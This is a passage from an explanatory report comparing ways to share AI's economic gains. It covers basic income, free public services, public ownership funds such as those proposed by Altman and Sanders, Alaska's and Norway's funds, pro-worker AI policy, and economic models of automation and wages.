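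She may still be better off, because her income has risen too, but part of her payment now goes to her landlord. How much depends on whether builders can add homes in the town or within commuting distance. Santens lists land value taxes among the ways to fund a UBI. A tax on land could recover part of the landlords' gain without reducing the amount of land.

The flats also count against Musk's June 2026 prediction that money "will stop being relevant", since the town would still have to decide who lived in them.

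### Existing services and dependence

Some versions of UBI would pay for the cash by abolishing public services. In 2006, the American writer Charles Murray proposed replacing the welfare state this way. A family could then receive 1,000 a month and lose schooling and health care worth more. Van Parijs and Vanderborght reject this and want the state to keep providing basic health insurance and schooling, partly because everyone benefits from living among healthy and educated people. They even say part of the basic income should come in kind.

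Keeping the services means finding the money elsewhere. The Belgian proposal of €600 a month and a French one of €500 are both below the official poverty line, and Van Parijs and Vanderborght chose such amounts because they seemed affordable. A UBI can leave services intact, avoid large tax rises or be enough to live on, but it is hard to see how it could do all three without a new source of revenue, which AI profits might provide.

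Whoever controls the money could also stop paying it. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* warns that work is most people's main source of bargaining power, and that a UBI could change how citizens take part in society once they lose that power. Marinescu worries that those who profit from AI will ask why they should pay for other people's problems. Santens points to Alaska's dividend, which began in 1982, and says residents regard it as their rightful share. The dividend shows that a universal payment can last for decades, though Alaskans have had jobs and wages throughout.

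Free services carry the same risk. A government can quietly cut a cash payment by leaving it unchanged while prices rise, whereas closing a hospital is hard to hide. On the other hand, people can save cash to use after the payments stop, which they can't do with a service such as free bus travel.

### Compared with universal basic provision

UBI and universal basic provision reward extra work equally if their budgets and taxes are the same. Neither has a means test if everyone receives it. They differ most in who makes the choices and who bears the risk when prices change.

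| Situation | Basic income | Universal basic provision |
|---|---|---|
| Someone doesn't want what is on offer | She buys something else | She gains nothing, unless she can exchange it for cash |
| Rents rise | The tenant pays, unless the payment rises too | The state pays for tenants in public flats |
| AI makes medical advice much cheaper | The patient keeps the saving | The state keeps the saving |
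| Someone becomes disabled | She applies for a supplement | Services can give her more care, after an assessment |
| Someone wants to save, move abroad or start a business | She can put the money towards it | She has to find the money elsewhere |
| The supplier is bad | She can switch, if there is a rival | She depends on the state to improve it |

Public housing doesn't by itself end a shortage of flats. If the state takes over 50 of a town's 100 flats, the tenants who get them are safe from rising rents, but everyone else competes for the remaining 50. Provision helps more when the state builds homes that private firms would not have built.

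The choice between cash and services also affects which scarce skills pay well. Someone with a basic income can spend part of it on cello lessons, so cash gives musicians more potential customers. Under universal basic provision, officials choose which services to fund, so a cellist would depend more on customers with earnings.

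## Sharing ownership of AI, and whether the baseline could be withdrawn

Cash payments and free services both depend on a government finding the money every year. Advocates of shared ownership would instead give people part of the assets that earn the money, either directly or through a public fund. They expect this to spread AI's gains more reliably and to be harder for politicians to take away.

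### The case for owning a share

Ownership of capital is much more concentrated than the ability to work. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka compare American Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. This concentration matters less while most people live on wages, but if AI moves income from wages to profits, income will come to be distributed more like shares.

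A shareholder's income tends to rise with profits. If a government instead taxes the profits and pays people $1,000 a month, the payment stays at $1,000 until a legislature raises it, even if the economy quadruples. Trammell and Ho point out that shareholders also keep receiving dividends if the company moves to another country, whereas the government might no longer be able to tax it.

Shares would also work as insurance, an argument that Growiec and colleagues take from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. Nobody knows how much work AI will replace. If it replaces most work, the shares should be valuable when people need them, and people will still have their wages if it replaces little.

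### Three stages of AI

The paper's model starts with two inputs to production. One is physical capital, which includes buildings, robots and computer chips. The other is cognitive work, meaning the instructions that machines follow, which can come from people or AI. Output is Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital, H is human cognitive work, AI is cognitive work done by AI, and G combines the last two into a single input, S.

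In the model, K and S are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. For example, a thousand robot programs accomplish little with only one robot. Each earns roughly what it contributes, so the scarcer one receives the larger share of income.

At first, AI is only a tool, and every task still needs a person. Better software raises output, but the supply of human work limits the increase. As software becomes abundant, its share of income falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to labour and physical capital.

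Next, AI takes over some essential tasks completely. People move into the tasks it can't do, where their work is scarce and well paid. AI's owners may earn very high incomes for a while, but spending gradually shifts towards the remaining human tasks, and owners' and workers' shares of income settle much as they did before. This is the stage that suits a baseline topped up with earnings from rare skills.

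In the last stage, AI can do every essential task, and human work is only a substitute for software that anyone with spare chips can copy. The chips and robots become the bottleneck, so physical capital's share of income tends towards 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software tend towards zero.

The mechanism is easier to follow in a simple version of the formula, Y = 2KS/(K + S), where physical capital's share of income is S/(K + S). Suppose an economy begins with 100 units of machines and 100 of human cognitive work, then gains 800 units of AI that do the same work as people.

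| | Before AI | AI added, machines fixed | AI added, nine times the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 180 | 900 |
| Income of physical capital | 50 | 162 | 450 |
| Income of AI software | 0 | 16 | 400 |
| Income of workers | 50 | 2 | 50 |

If the number of machines stays fixed, output rises by 80 percent and wages fall by 96 percent. If firms also build nine times as many machines, wages recover to 50, but workers receive under 6 percent of income instead of half. Labour's share of income falls sharply in both cases. Whether the money goes to hardware or software depends on which grows faster.

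The paper's forecast that AI software will earn almost nothing is less secure than its forecast for wages. One baseline assumption is that physical capital and cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run, which would keep their shares steady under the paper's own example formula. Hardware's share approaches one only if AI's abilities keep growing faster than the stock of machines.

The model also does not specify what buyers will prefer. If Imas is right that they will keep choosing people for some kinds of work, the economy stays in the middle stage.

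### Which policies reach the money

An equal payment to everyone leaves the gaps between people as wide as they were, so in the model its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies targeting the ownership of physical capital, or the income from it, will achieve a lasting reduction in inequality. "Only" is a bit too strong, because their summary also credits taxes on land, energy and consumption with reducing income inequality, though less reliably. A "token tax", which charges for each unit of text that an AI model processes, would eventually raise little because it targets a part of the economy whose share is shrinking.

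A capital tax of nearly 100 percent, paid out equally, would produce almost the same incomes as giving everyone an equal share of the capital, so the model doesn't show that sharing ownership is better than taxing owners. But under the tax, the owners still control the assets, so they can hide profits, move abroad or lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than the economy. The paper offers this last step as speculation.

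### Countries without AI firms

Most countries would buy their AI from abroad. The model allows for this by letting foreigners own a fraction of a country's AI and physical capital and take their earnings out of the country. Suppose a country spends 100 on AI services and foreigners own 90 percent of the suppliers. Sharing out the domestically owned part gives citizens a claim on the earnings from only 10 of that spending. Inequality within the country might even fall, because the people getting rich live elsewhere, but the country's total income would be lower. The algebra is the same if an autonomous AI keeps the earnings for itself.

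Such a country has a few options, none of them easy. The paper describes one universal basic capital (UBC) plan that would base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, wherever its headquarters are. A public fund could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, but it would need money to start with. If the country has data centres, it could tax the land and electricity they use, and those taxes would be harder to avoid.

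A dividend paid only by the countries that host AI companies would leave out people in other countries. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", but his proposed dividend, like Santens's, would go only to Americans.

### Altman's plans

In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed sharing ownership through an American Equity Fund, which would distribute shares and cash to every adult. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, so this would raise up to $2 trillion a year, or about $7,400 for each of roughly 270 million adults.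 He expected growth to lift this to $13,500 within a decade.

Ownership would change hands slowly. Existing shareholders would keep 97.5 percent of their stake each year, so the public would need about 27 years to own half of a company, even if nobody sold.

Under universal basic compute, which Altman suggested later, an AI company would still own the data centre, and each citizen would have a claim on some of its computing time. That claim could be valuable if hardware is the bottleneck. But a claim on a fixed number of answers, unlike one on a fixed percentage of the data centre's capacity, would lose value as answers became cheaper to produce. Someone with no other income would also have to sell most of her computing time to pay for food, so she would in effect receive a basic income that varied unpredictably with the price of computing time.

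On April 30, 2026, Altman said that he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as now wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". His 2021 plan already gave people shares, so the change is smaller than it sounds. The new wording leaves open whether citizens would get any control, because shares can carry votes but computing time doesn't.

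### OpenAI's public wealth fund

Earlier that April, OpenAI published policy proposals that included a national investment fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens, according to a passage Gardels quotes. The proposal leaves governments and AI companies to work out where the first money would come from, so nobody can say how much a citizen would receive. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the company had received more than 400 responses by June.

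Futurism objected that such a fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. Owning many kinds of business would reduce that risk, but in a general crash, payments could fall just as people were losing their jobs. A fund can make that fall less sharp by paying out a small percentage of its value, averaged over several years.

### Half of the AI companies

Bernie Sanders's plan is much more specific. His Senate office announced the bill on June 18, 2026, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on the biggest AI companies. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the threshold at $200 million a year in AI-related sales, and companies that passed it later would also pay. A company with other lines of business would have to split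 off its AI business, so that the public owned half of only that business.

A seven-member commission would manage the shares and vote with them. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Each year the fund would pay 5 percent of its value to the Treasury, for direct payments and for services such as health care and housing. For a $7 trillion fund, that comes to $350 billion, or about $1,030 in cash for each American if none of it went to services.

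It is unclear where the 5 percent would come from. Companies that spend all their revenue on data centres have no profits to distribute, and Zuckerman notes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that both OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have struggled to make a profit. The fund might have to sell shares instead. If it sold 5 percent of its holding in each company every year and bought no more, its stakes would halve in about 14 years.

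Sanders's office also promises that if the companies lose value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, so it could not lose an investment. But if share prices halved, the payment would fall to about $515, and families relying on it would have less to live on.

The commission would also have conflicting duties. The bill requires it to promote public safety and to keep the fund financially sound. Voting to delay a profitable but dangerous AI system might shrink everyone's next payment. Zuckerman worries that a public fund could end up protecting AI companies from regulation and competition. Even a small stake raises this concern, though it would pay people very little. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, described reported talks about giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI.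 At the $850 billion valuation given by Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, that stake would be worth about $125 per American, or some $6 a year at a 5 percent payout.

Sharing ownership of AI is popular. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69 percent of people surveyed would force AI companies to give half of their stock to a public fund. Donald Trump told reporters that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means changing who owns assets before the income arrives,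 which is the aim of UBC.

### Shares that nobody can sell

In a typical UBC plan, large companies would transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue an equal "supershare" to every citizen. Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because inequality would otherwise return. Something similar happened in Russia, where the government began giving citizens vouchers in 1992 that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people quickly sold theirs for very little, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

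A ban on selling shares looks paternalistic, and Trammell and Ho ask why the state shouldn't just pay cash and let people buy shares if they want them. One answer they give doesn't depend on people making mistakes. Someone who sells her share gets the full price, but if millions do the same, ownership becomes concentrated and everyone has to live with a few very powerful owners. They also suggest that a large public fund might invest more cheaply than millions of small shareholders and use its votes more easily.

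| Plan | Who holds the asset | What a citizen receives |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's equity fund (2021) | Citizens, once the fund distributes the shares | Shares and cash every year |
| Universal basic compute | The company that owns the data centre | Computing time to use, sell or give away |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A national fund | Possibly a share of the returns, of unstated size |
| Sanders's fund | A federal fund run by a commission | About $1,030 a year at first, or less cash and more services |
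| UBC with supershares | A public fund, on citizens' behalf | Income from a share that she can't sell |

### Why people might lose the power to object

The most serious worry about any baseline is that its recipients might be unable to defend it. Trammell and Ho argue this from history. Industry needed healthy, literate workers and brought them together in cities, where they could organise. Strikes cost owners money, which helped workers win the vote and the welfare state. If robots did all the work, a strike would cost owners nothing, and people would depend on the state to keep paying them and on companies to keep obeying the state.

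For this reason Trammell and Ho rank schemes by how much control over capital they give to citizens. They place voluntary gifts from the owners below UBI, and UBC with "kill switches" above ordinary UBC. These switches would let each citizen shut down or even destroy some piece of valuable equipment, which would restore something like the power to strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and would bring immense risks if done badly. For example, a switch meant to stop a greedy company's robots might also cut off a hospital's power.

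They also answer their own argument by pointing out that rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't need, including disabled people and, above all, the elderly. Taxpayers keep this arrangement going by punishing one another for cheating, and it need not end.

Such support can last, but the reply depends on conditions that full automation would remove. Pensioners vote, most of them used to work, and nearly every worker expects to become one. Disabled people are a closer comparison, but anyone might become disabled, so workers have a selfish reason to keep that support too. Both groups live among millions of workers who have bargaining power and want the same protection for themselves. Under full automation, only the owners would have that power.

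A government could take away shares too. The Sanders bill would take half of the existing owners' stock within 90 days of becoming law. A later legislature could do the same to citizens' supershares, or tax away their dividends. Ownership adds a legal claim that courts recognise, but this only helps while the courts are independent.

### Alaska cut its dividend

Alaska pays its dividend out of a fund built on oil revenue. The state constitution protects the money in the fund, but not the dividend.

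For decades Alaska set its dividend using a formula based on the fund's earnings. Then oil prices collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Opponents sued, but in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature has to approve the dividend every year like any other spending, and that the governor can veto it. Ever since, the state has paid less than the old formula would give.

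In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, and the fund held more than $89 billion, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary. The fund's holdings were worth about $120,000 for every Alaskan. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but prices have more than tripled since, so the 2025 payment bought less than a third as much.

Public ownership protected Alaska's fund much better than it protected the dividend. The fund survived, and its earnings still benefit Alaskans because the legislature now spends much of them on public services. But the state could have closed its deficit with an income tax, which Alaska does not have and which would have fallen mostly on people with high earnings. It cut the dividend instead, which took the same amount from everyone and therefore a much larger share of a poor family's income. This happened in a democracy where most adults had jobs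 and many regarded the payment as theirs by right.

### Norway saves and the Gulf states provide

Norway's fund, established in 1990, helps to pay for public services instead of paying citizens a dividend. It holds well over $2 trillion, which Zuckerman puts at more than $390,000 per citizen. A guideline adopted in 2017 limits average withdrawals to about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, or roughly $11,700 per citizen. Parliament could change the guideline at any time, but successive governments have broadly respected it. It probably helps that cutting the fund's contribution would mean closing services or raising taxes, which voters would notice.

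An AI fund could not easily repeat Norway's success. The Sanders fund would start with about $20,600 per American, around a nineteenth of what Norway's fund holds per citizen. It would also hold only AI companies, whereas Norway's fund invests in thousands of businesses abroad, so a bad decade for one industry does limited damage. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are very different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. One difference is that an oil field can't move abroad. Norway was also a stable democracy before it found oil. Most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway is weak evidence about a state that no longer needs its people's labour.

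The Gulf monarchies come closer. Oil and gas fund much of their government spending, and foreigners do most of the private-sector work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, close to nine in ten residents are foreign. For decades, citizens have received free schooling and health care, help with housing, cheap energy and often a comfortable government job, while paying no tax on their salaries. This is the closest existing example of a universal basic provision funded by something other than work.

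But the foreign workers who build and clean these countries get very little of these benefits, and citizens can lose them with little say in the matter. Saudi Arabia cut allowances for government employees in 2016, restored them the next year, and in 2020 tripled its sales tax to 15 percent while suspending a cost-of-living payment. Kuwait had the region's strongest elected parliament until the emir dissolved it in 2024. The government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and people who lose citizenship can lose the whole baseline at once.

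These rulers are generous partly because they fear unrest. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic food for more than a year, and Saudi Arabia announced new spending of about $130 billion. So people whose labour the state doesn't need can still have some influence, because they can protest in large numbers. Advanced AI might end that influence. Trammell and Ho raise the possibility of autonomous drones that let the richest people exert undue political power, and a ruler with such drones would have less reason to fear mass protests.

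### When the supplier is an AI company

Access to capable AI, the part of universal basic provision that Mustafa Suleyman described, would probably come from companies like his own. The most developed version is the "Right to AI" in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. It would treat access as essential infrastructure and make it affordable and widely available. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*, the proposal is meant to reach schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities.

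In *To get AI right, it should be a right* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, promised useful free tools, but not unrestricted access to the most advanced systems. He pointed out that most OpenAI users already pay nothing. Under this arrangement, the company keeps the model and the data centre, and decides what counts as useful. If scarce skills come to depend on having the best AI, a baseline of second-best tools would leave poorer people at a disadvantage in competing for higher incomes.

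A free service is also easy to withdraw. A company can weaken its free AI overnight, fill it with advertising or close it to save money, whereas a council usually has to give notice and go to court to evict a tenant. Trammell and Ho rank this kind of provision near the bottom, close to voluntary gifts from the owners. They know of nobody who proposes relying on such gifts. Weeks similarly warns that compute credits could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations.

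Governments could pay for what would otherwise be a gift, which would give them a contract to enforce. However, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* objects that the public would then be subsidising OpenAI's expansion. A state that depended on one supplier would also be in a weak position to negotiate a renewal.

Competition would help more. Lehane wants people to be able to switch between AI services and take their data with them, which would reduce the harm if any one company withdrew its service. Downloadable models would protect people further, because a company can't take back a copy that is already running on someone else's machine. But the most capable models need far more computing power than a household has, so people would have to run them on machines that someone else owns. A public data centre with a legal duty to serve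 every resident could supply that computing power, though the legislature would still have to approve the money for its electricity.

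## Relying on wages, prices and existing safety nets

Every baseline described so far needs a new programme, which a later government could cut. Some people would rather not create one, though they disagree about what will happen to wages. A group of economists wants to keep wages up by changing what AI companies build. Researchers who expect AI to spread slowly want to improve ordinary benefits. Some AI entrepreneurs expect wages to collapse but think most people will live well on savings, pensions and other transfers.

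### Tools that make workers more valuable

An American school crossing guard earns about $40,000 a year and an air traffic controller about $145,000, although both prevent collisions. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days, while air traffic control takes years of training. The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson explain in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) that expertise pays well only if it is both necessary and scarce. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes people's skills more valuable by expanding what they can do.

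One thought experiment involves three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay is $79,000. The first tells an untrained person what to do, so airlines stop paying for expertise. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with hardly any experts to displace.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that only technologies that create new tasks, like the spacecraft tool, are unambiguously good for workers. Faster tools for existing tasks can lower pay because the price of the work may fall by more than output rises. New tasks have been a large source of work in the past. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

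They argue that companies build too few such tools partly because automation can be profitable without being efficient. Suppose a firm pays a worker 120, and her work would be worth 100 in her next-best job. The extra 20 is economic rent. A machine that does her job for 110 saves the firm 10, but it uses resources worth 110 to free up labour worth only 100. They also blame the AI field's fixation on machines that outdo people at everything. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, likewise think too much research goes into replacing people and too little into teams of people and AI.

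### Who decides what to automate

Daron Acemoglu also criticised UBI directly in a 2019 column, comparing it to Rome's bread and circuses, which kept people quiet without giving them opportunities or political power. He preferred a negative income tax because it would cost far less, but this argument is weak because the two schemes can leave everyone with the same income. His point about power is stronger, and he and Simon Johnson repeated it in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, where they called UBI defeatist.

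Liu develops this objection in *Beyond Redistribution*. Amazon's managers choose which warehouse tasks to automate, and shops chose self-checkouts to shift work onto customers. A monthly payment would leave those choices with the same people. A free flat would too, so her objection applies equally to universal basic provision.

Liu also worries that firms would automate more aggressively if they knew the state would compensate the people they replaced. But firms already bear little of the income that replaced workers lose, so a UBI would hardly change their costs, though it might weaken public opposition to automation. Liu proposes stronger unions, employee ownership and bargaining across whole industries. She accepts that UBI could reduce inequality, so a country could adopt it alongside these measures.

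### Nine policies and one sceptic

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies, which would work on developers in different ways.

| Policy | How it could change what firms build |
|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and schools | Developers would make tools for nurses and teachers because governments would pay for them |
| Hire AI experts in government | Officials could specify useful tools and recognise bad ones |
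| Direct research grants | More researchers would study how AI can help people decide and learn |
| Offer competitive prizes | Rival teams would try different designs instead of following one specification |
| Tax labour and machines equally | Firms would stop buying machines that win only because of the tax difference |
| Enforce competition law | Start-ups would depend less on selling to, or selling out to, the dominant AI firms |
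| Give workers a say | Employers would find it harder to introduce intrusive surveillance or untested AI |
| Protect workers' expertise | Firms would have to pay people to train AI that imitates them |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Tools that let nurses do some of a doctor's work would have legal buyers |

The tax change has the clearest logic. Suppose that, before tax, a job costs 100 if a person does it and 110 if a machine does. If the state taxes labour at 25 percent and machines at 5 percent, the person costs the firm 125 and the machine 115.5, so the firm buys the machine. If both are taxed at 15 percent, the person costs 115 and the machine 126.5, so the firm keeps the worker.

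In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Gans finds most of the list unobjectionable but says it has no obvious connection to a market failure. He also thinks the definition contradicts itself, because a tool that gives more people a skill makes the skill less scarce. Education does the same, yet universal literacy isn't considered anti-worker. Figures from Acemoglu and colleagues support him. Between 2000 and 2018, as new technology made the work easier to enter, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 to 780,000. Their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average. Existing drivers had reason to complain, but drivers' combined earnings more than doubled relative to the average worker's pay.

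Gans is right that nobody can reliably predict which tools will be good or bad. That is an argument against subsidising particular tools, but not against equal taxes, which don't require officials to make such predictions.

Steering AI could create new scarce skills that earn higher incomes. But it would make universal basic provision harder to fund, because more of the gains would reach people as wages, leaving less as AI profits.

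This approach depends on AI continuing to need skilled people to work with it. Acemoglu and colleagues think that AI makes too many mistakes to act alone when the stakes are high, but can still help an expert, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor. They also believe that AGI is distant. Researchers can test whether AI still needs experts by comparing AI alone with an expert who uses the same AI. So far, some pairs have done better than both the person and the AI working alone, while others have done worse than one of them. The case for building assistants would fail if AI alone outperformed experts using AI in most expert work, or if AI took over new tasks before people had earned back the cost of learning them.

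### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the technology improves. They compare it to electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. The large gains came some 40 years later, after they had rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Although 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it took up at most 3.5 percent of work hours.

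In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) applied this to software. Coding and debugging are about a third of an engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for whether it works. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, each engineer could finish only 1.5 times as many projects. Cheaper software could then attract enough new customers to keep all the engineers busy.

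His evidence about translators is less clear. In the keynote he said their employment had stayed roughly stable, but the 2025 essay put them among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Acemoglu and colleagues report a modest decline in the United States.

In May 2026, the two wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that rapid, widespread job loss was unlikely. If change takes decades, a government can help people as they lose their jobs and doesn't need to pay everyone. The two still want governments to strengthen existing safety nets, train workers and compensate people who lose from automation.

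### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If she used to earn 60,000 and finds work at 40,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays her 10,000 a year, usually for a limited time. She receives nothing from it while unemployed, so she has a reason to accept the job. Once she is working, her payment falls by 500 for every extra 1,000 she earns, a withdrawal rate of 50 percent.

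*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports research suggesting that wage insurance raised the long-term earnings of workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The American programme that provided it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022, so this part of the safety net would need rebuilding. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards is optimistic about what good policies can do, but in an interview with Newton (*An economist’s case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*), she contrasted making policies good with "leaving them to rot for decades".

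Retraining has a weaker record. Tawil describes a large American programme whose benefits faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Technical and health courses have worked better than courses in sales or services, but AI seems to threaten many technical jobs too.

Wage insurance, like unemployment insurance, leaves out graduates who never get a first job. A Stanford study cited by Tawil found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to other workers. Other studies conflict with this finding, including one described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, which found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations.

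### What if it spreads quickly?

The comparison with electricity is less reassuring if new companies can skip the reorganisation. A start-up can arrange its work around AI from the first day and take customers from older rivals. In an experiment Tawil cites, start-ups randomly chosen for training in how to use AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. If they are, wage insurance designed for a few displaced workers at a time would face millions of claims at once, and claimants would find few new jobs.

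A country could probably wait until it needed a basic income before introducing one. In 2020, the American government began sending payments to most households within weeks of Congress approving them. Providing housing would require an earlier start, because a country could not build millions of flats that quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's slow-diffusion view concerns how employers use AI, so an impressive new model would not refute it. Software is a better test because engineers adopted AI early. The view would be wrong if engineers' employment and pay both fell steeply within a few years while companies produced more software, and the same then happened in other professions.

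That test should include pay because employers could keep adding jobs while AI holds down wages. Novak (2026) complains in *The New York Times Doesn’t Understand AI’s Role in Suppressing Wages* that a newspaper article on AI and employment never mentioned wages. According to the newspaper article, accounting, legal services and finance had mostly added jobs in October 2026.

### Letting wages collapse

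In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect AI to automate all human labour and push wages down, possibly below what a person needs to survive. They also expect most people to become vastly richer, because wages are only one source of income. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have a financial interest in automation being seen as beneficial.

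Barnett and colleagues cite child labour as a historical precedent and think adults could be the next to stop working. Machines made families rich enough to manage without their children's wages, and societies then sent children to school and banned most child labour. But those children had parents with rising wages to support them, and an adult without work or property has no one to do the same.

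Savings would help only people who already have them. If shares rose in line with a tenfold increase in GDP, someone with 20,000 invested would have 200,000. At a 4 percent return, that would pay 8,000 a year, which is enough for a comfortable retirement only if living costs fall a long way.

Cheaper goods would not make up for lost wages either. Suppose a woman's pay falls from 3,000 to 300 a month, her rent stays at 1,000, and everything else becomes 95 percent cheaper. Her 300 would buy as many other goods as 6,000 did before, but it would not cover her rent, and she would lose her home.

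Barnett and colleagues admit that people who own almost nothing might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, because social spending there has grown from under 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent. They also argue that the rich can't be as powerful as people think, because they have failed to stop progressive taxation. Their reassurance to people who own nothing therefore depends on a prediction that voters will look after them, and they make no such prediction for people in poor countries.

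The prediction also requires much more than existing transfers. They calculate that if GDP and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year. This would effectively be a basic income, about nine times as large as the one Santens proposes. Social Security could not provide it under its present rules, because a retirement pension generally requires about ten years of paid work and most of the money comes from taxes on wages. Congress would have to change both who qualifies and how the program is funded.

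Barnett and colleagues' comparison with Qatar has the same difficulty. They liken AI to Qatar's migrant workers and humanity to its citizens, whose minimum pensions exceed $5,700 a month. But the Qatari state guarantees those pensions to citizens, so the example supports a baseline.

Trammell and Ho's account of the welfare state is the strongest objection to this optimistic forecast. Social spending grew while owners needed workers, and under full automation they would no longer need them. Evidence against the forecast could appear well before full automation. The forecast would be failing if AI drove down wages in a rich democracy and the poorest households could afford less housing, food and care even as GDP grew.

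## Who has received the gains from automation

Barnett and colleagues predict that automation will make most people richer even as wages collapse. Economists have spent decades measuring who gained from earlier machines that replaced human work. They have found that workers' share of income has fallen, which seems hard to reconcile with another finding, that consumers appear to have received nearly all of the benefit.

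### How a machine changes pay

Much of the recent research uses a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that treats production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A new machine takes tasks away from people, which lowers the share of spending that goes to workers (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Over longer periods, new tasks appear that people initially do better than machines, and these raise workers' share again.

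Suppose everything an economy produces requires ten tasks, and buyers always spend a tenth of their money on each. People do six of the tasks and machines do four, so wages are 60 percent of income. Then a machine takes over one of the six. The number of workers stays the same, so average pay changes in proportion to total wages.

| | Output | Tasks people do | Total wages | Income of machine owners | Labour share |
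|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 6 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| A mediocre machine takes one task | 110 | 5 | 55 | 55 | 50% |
| An excellent machine takes one task | 130 | 5 | 65 | 65 | 50% |
| A new human task then replaces an old machine task | 130 | 6 | 78 | 52 | 60% |

The labour share falls by the same amount whichever machine is adopted, but wages rise only if output grows by more than 20 percent. Many machines raise output by much less than that. If a machine cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent, and the task made up a tenth of all costs, total costs fall by only 3 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" because they can replace people without making anyone much richer.

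The table assumes that buyers never change how they divide their spending. If they spend a larger share on work that people still do, as Imas expects, workers would do better than the table shows.

### Robots and office software

The studies in this part and the next date from before 2025 and cover older technology, such as welding robots and payroll software.

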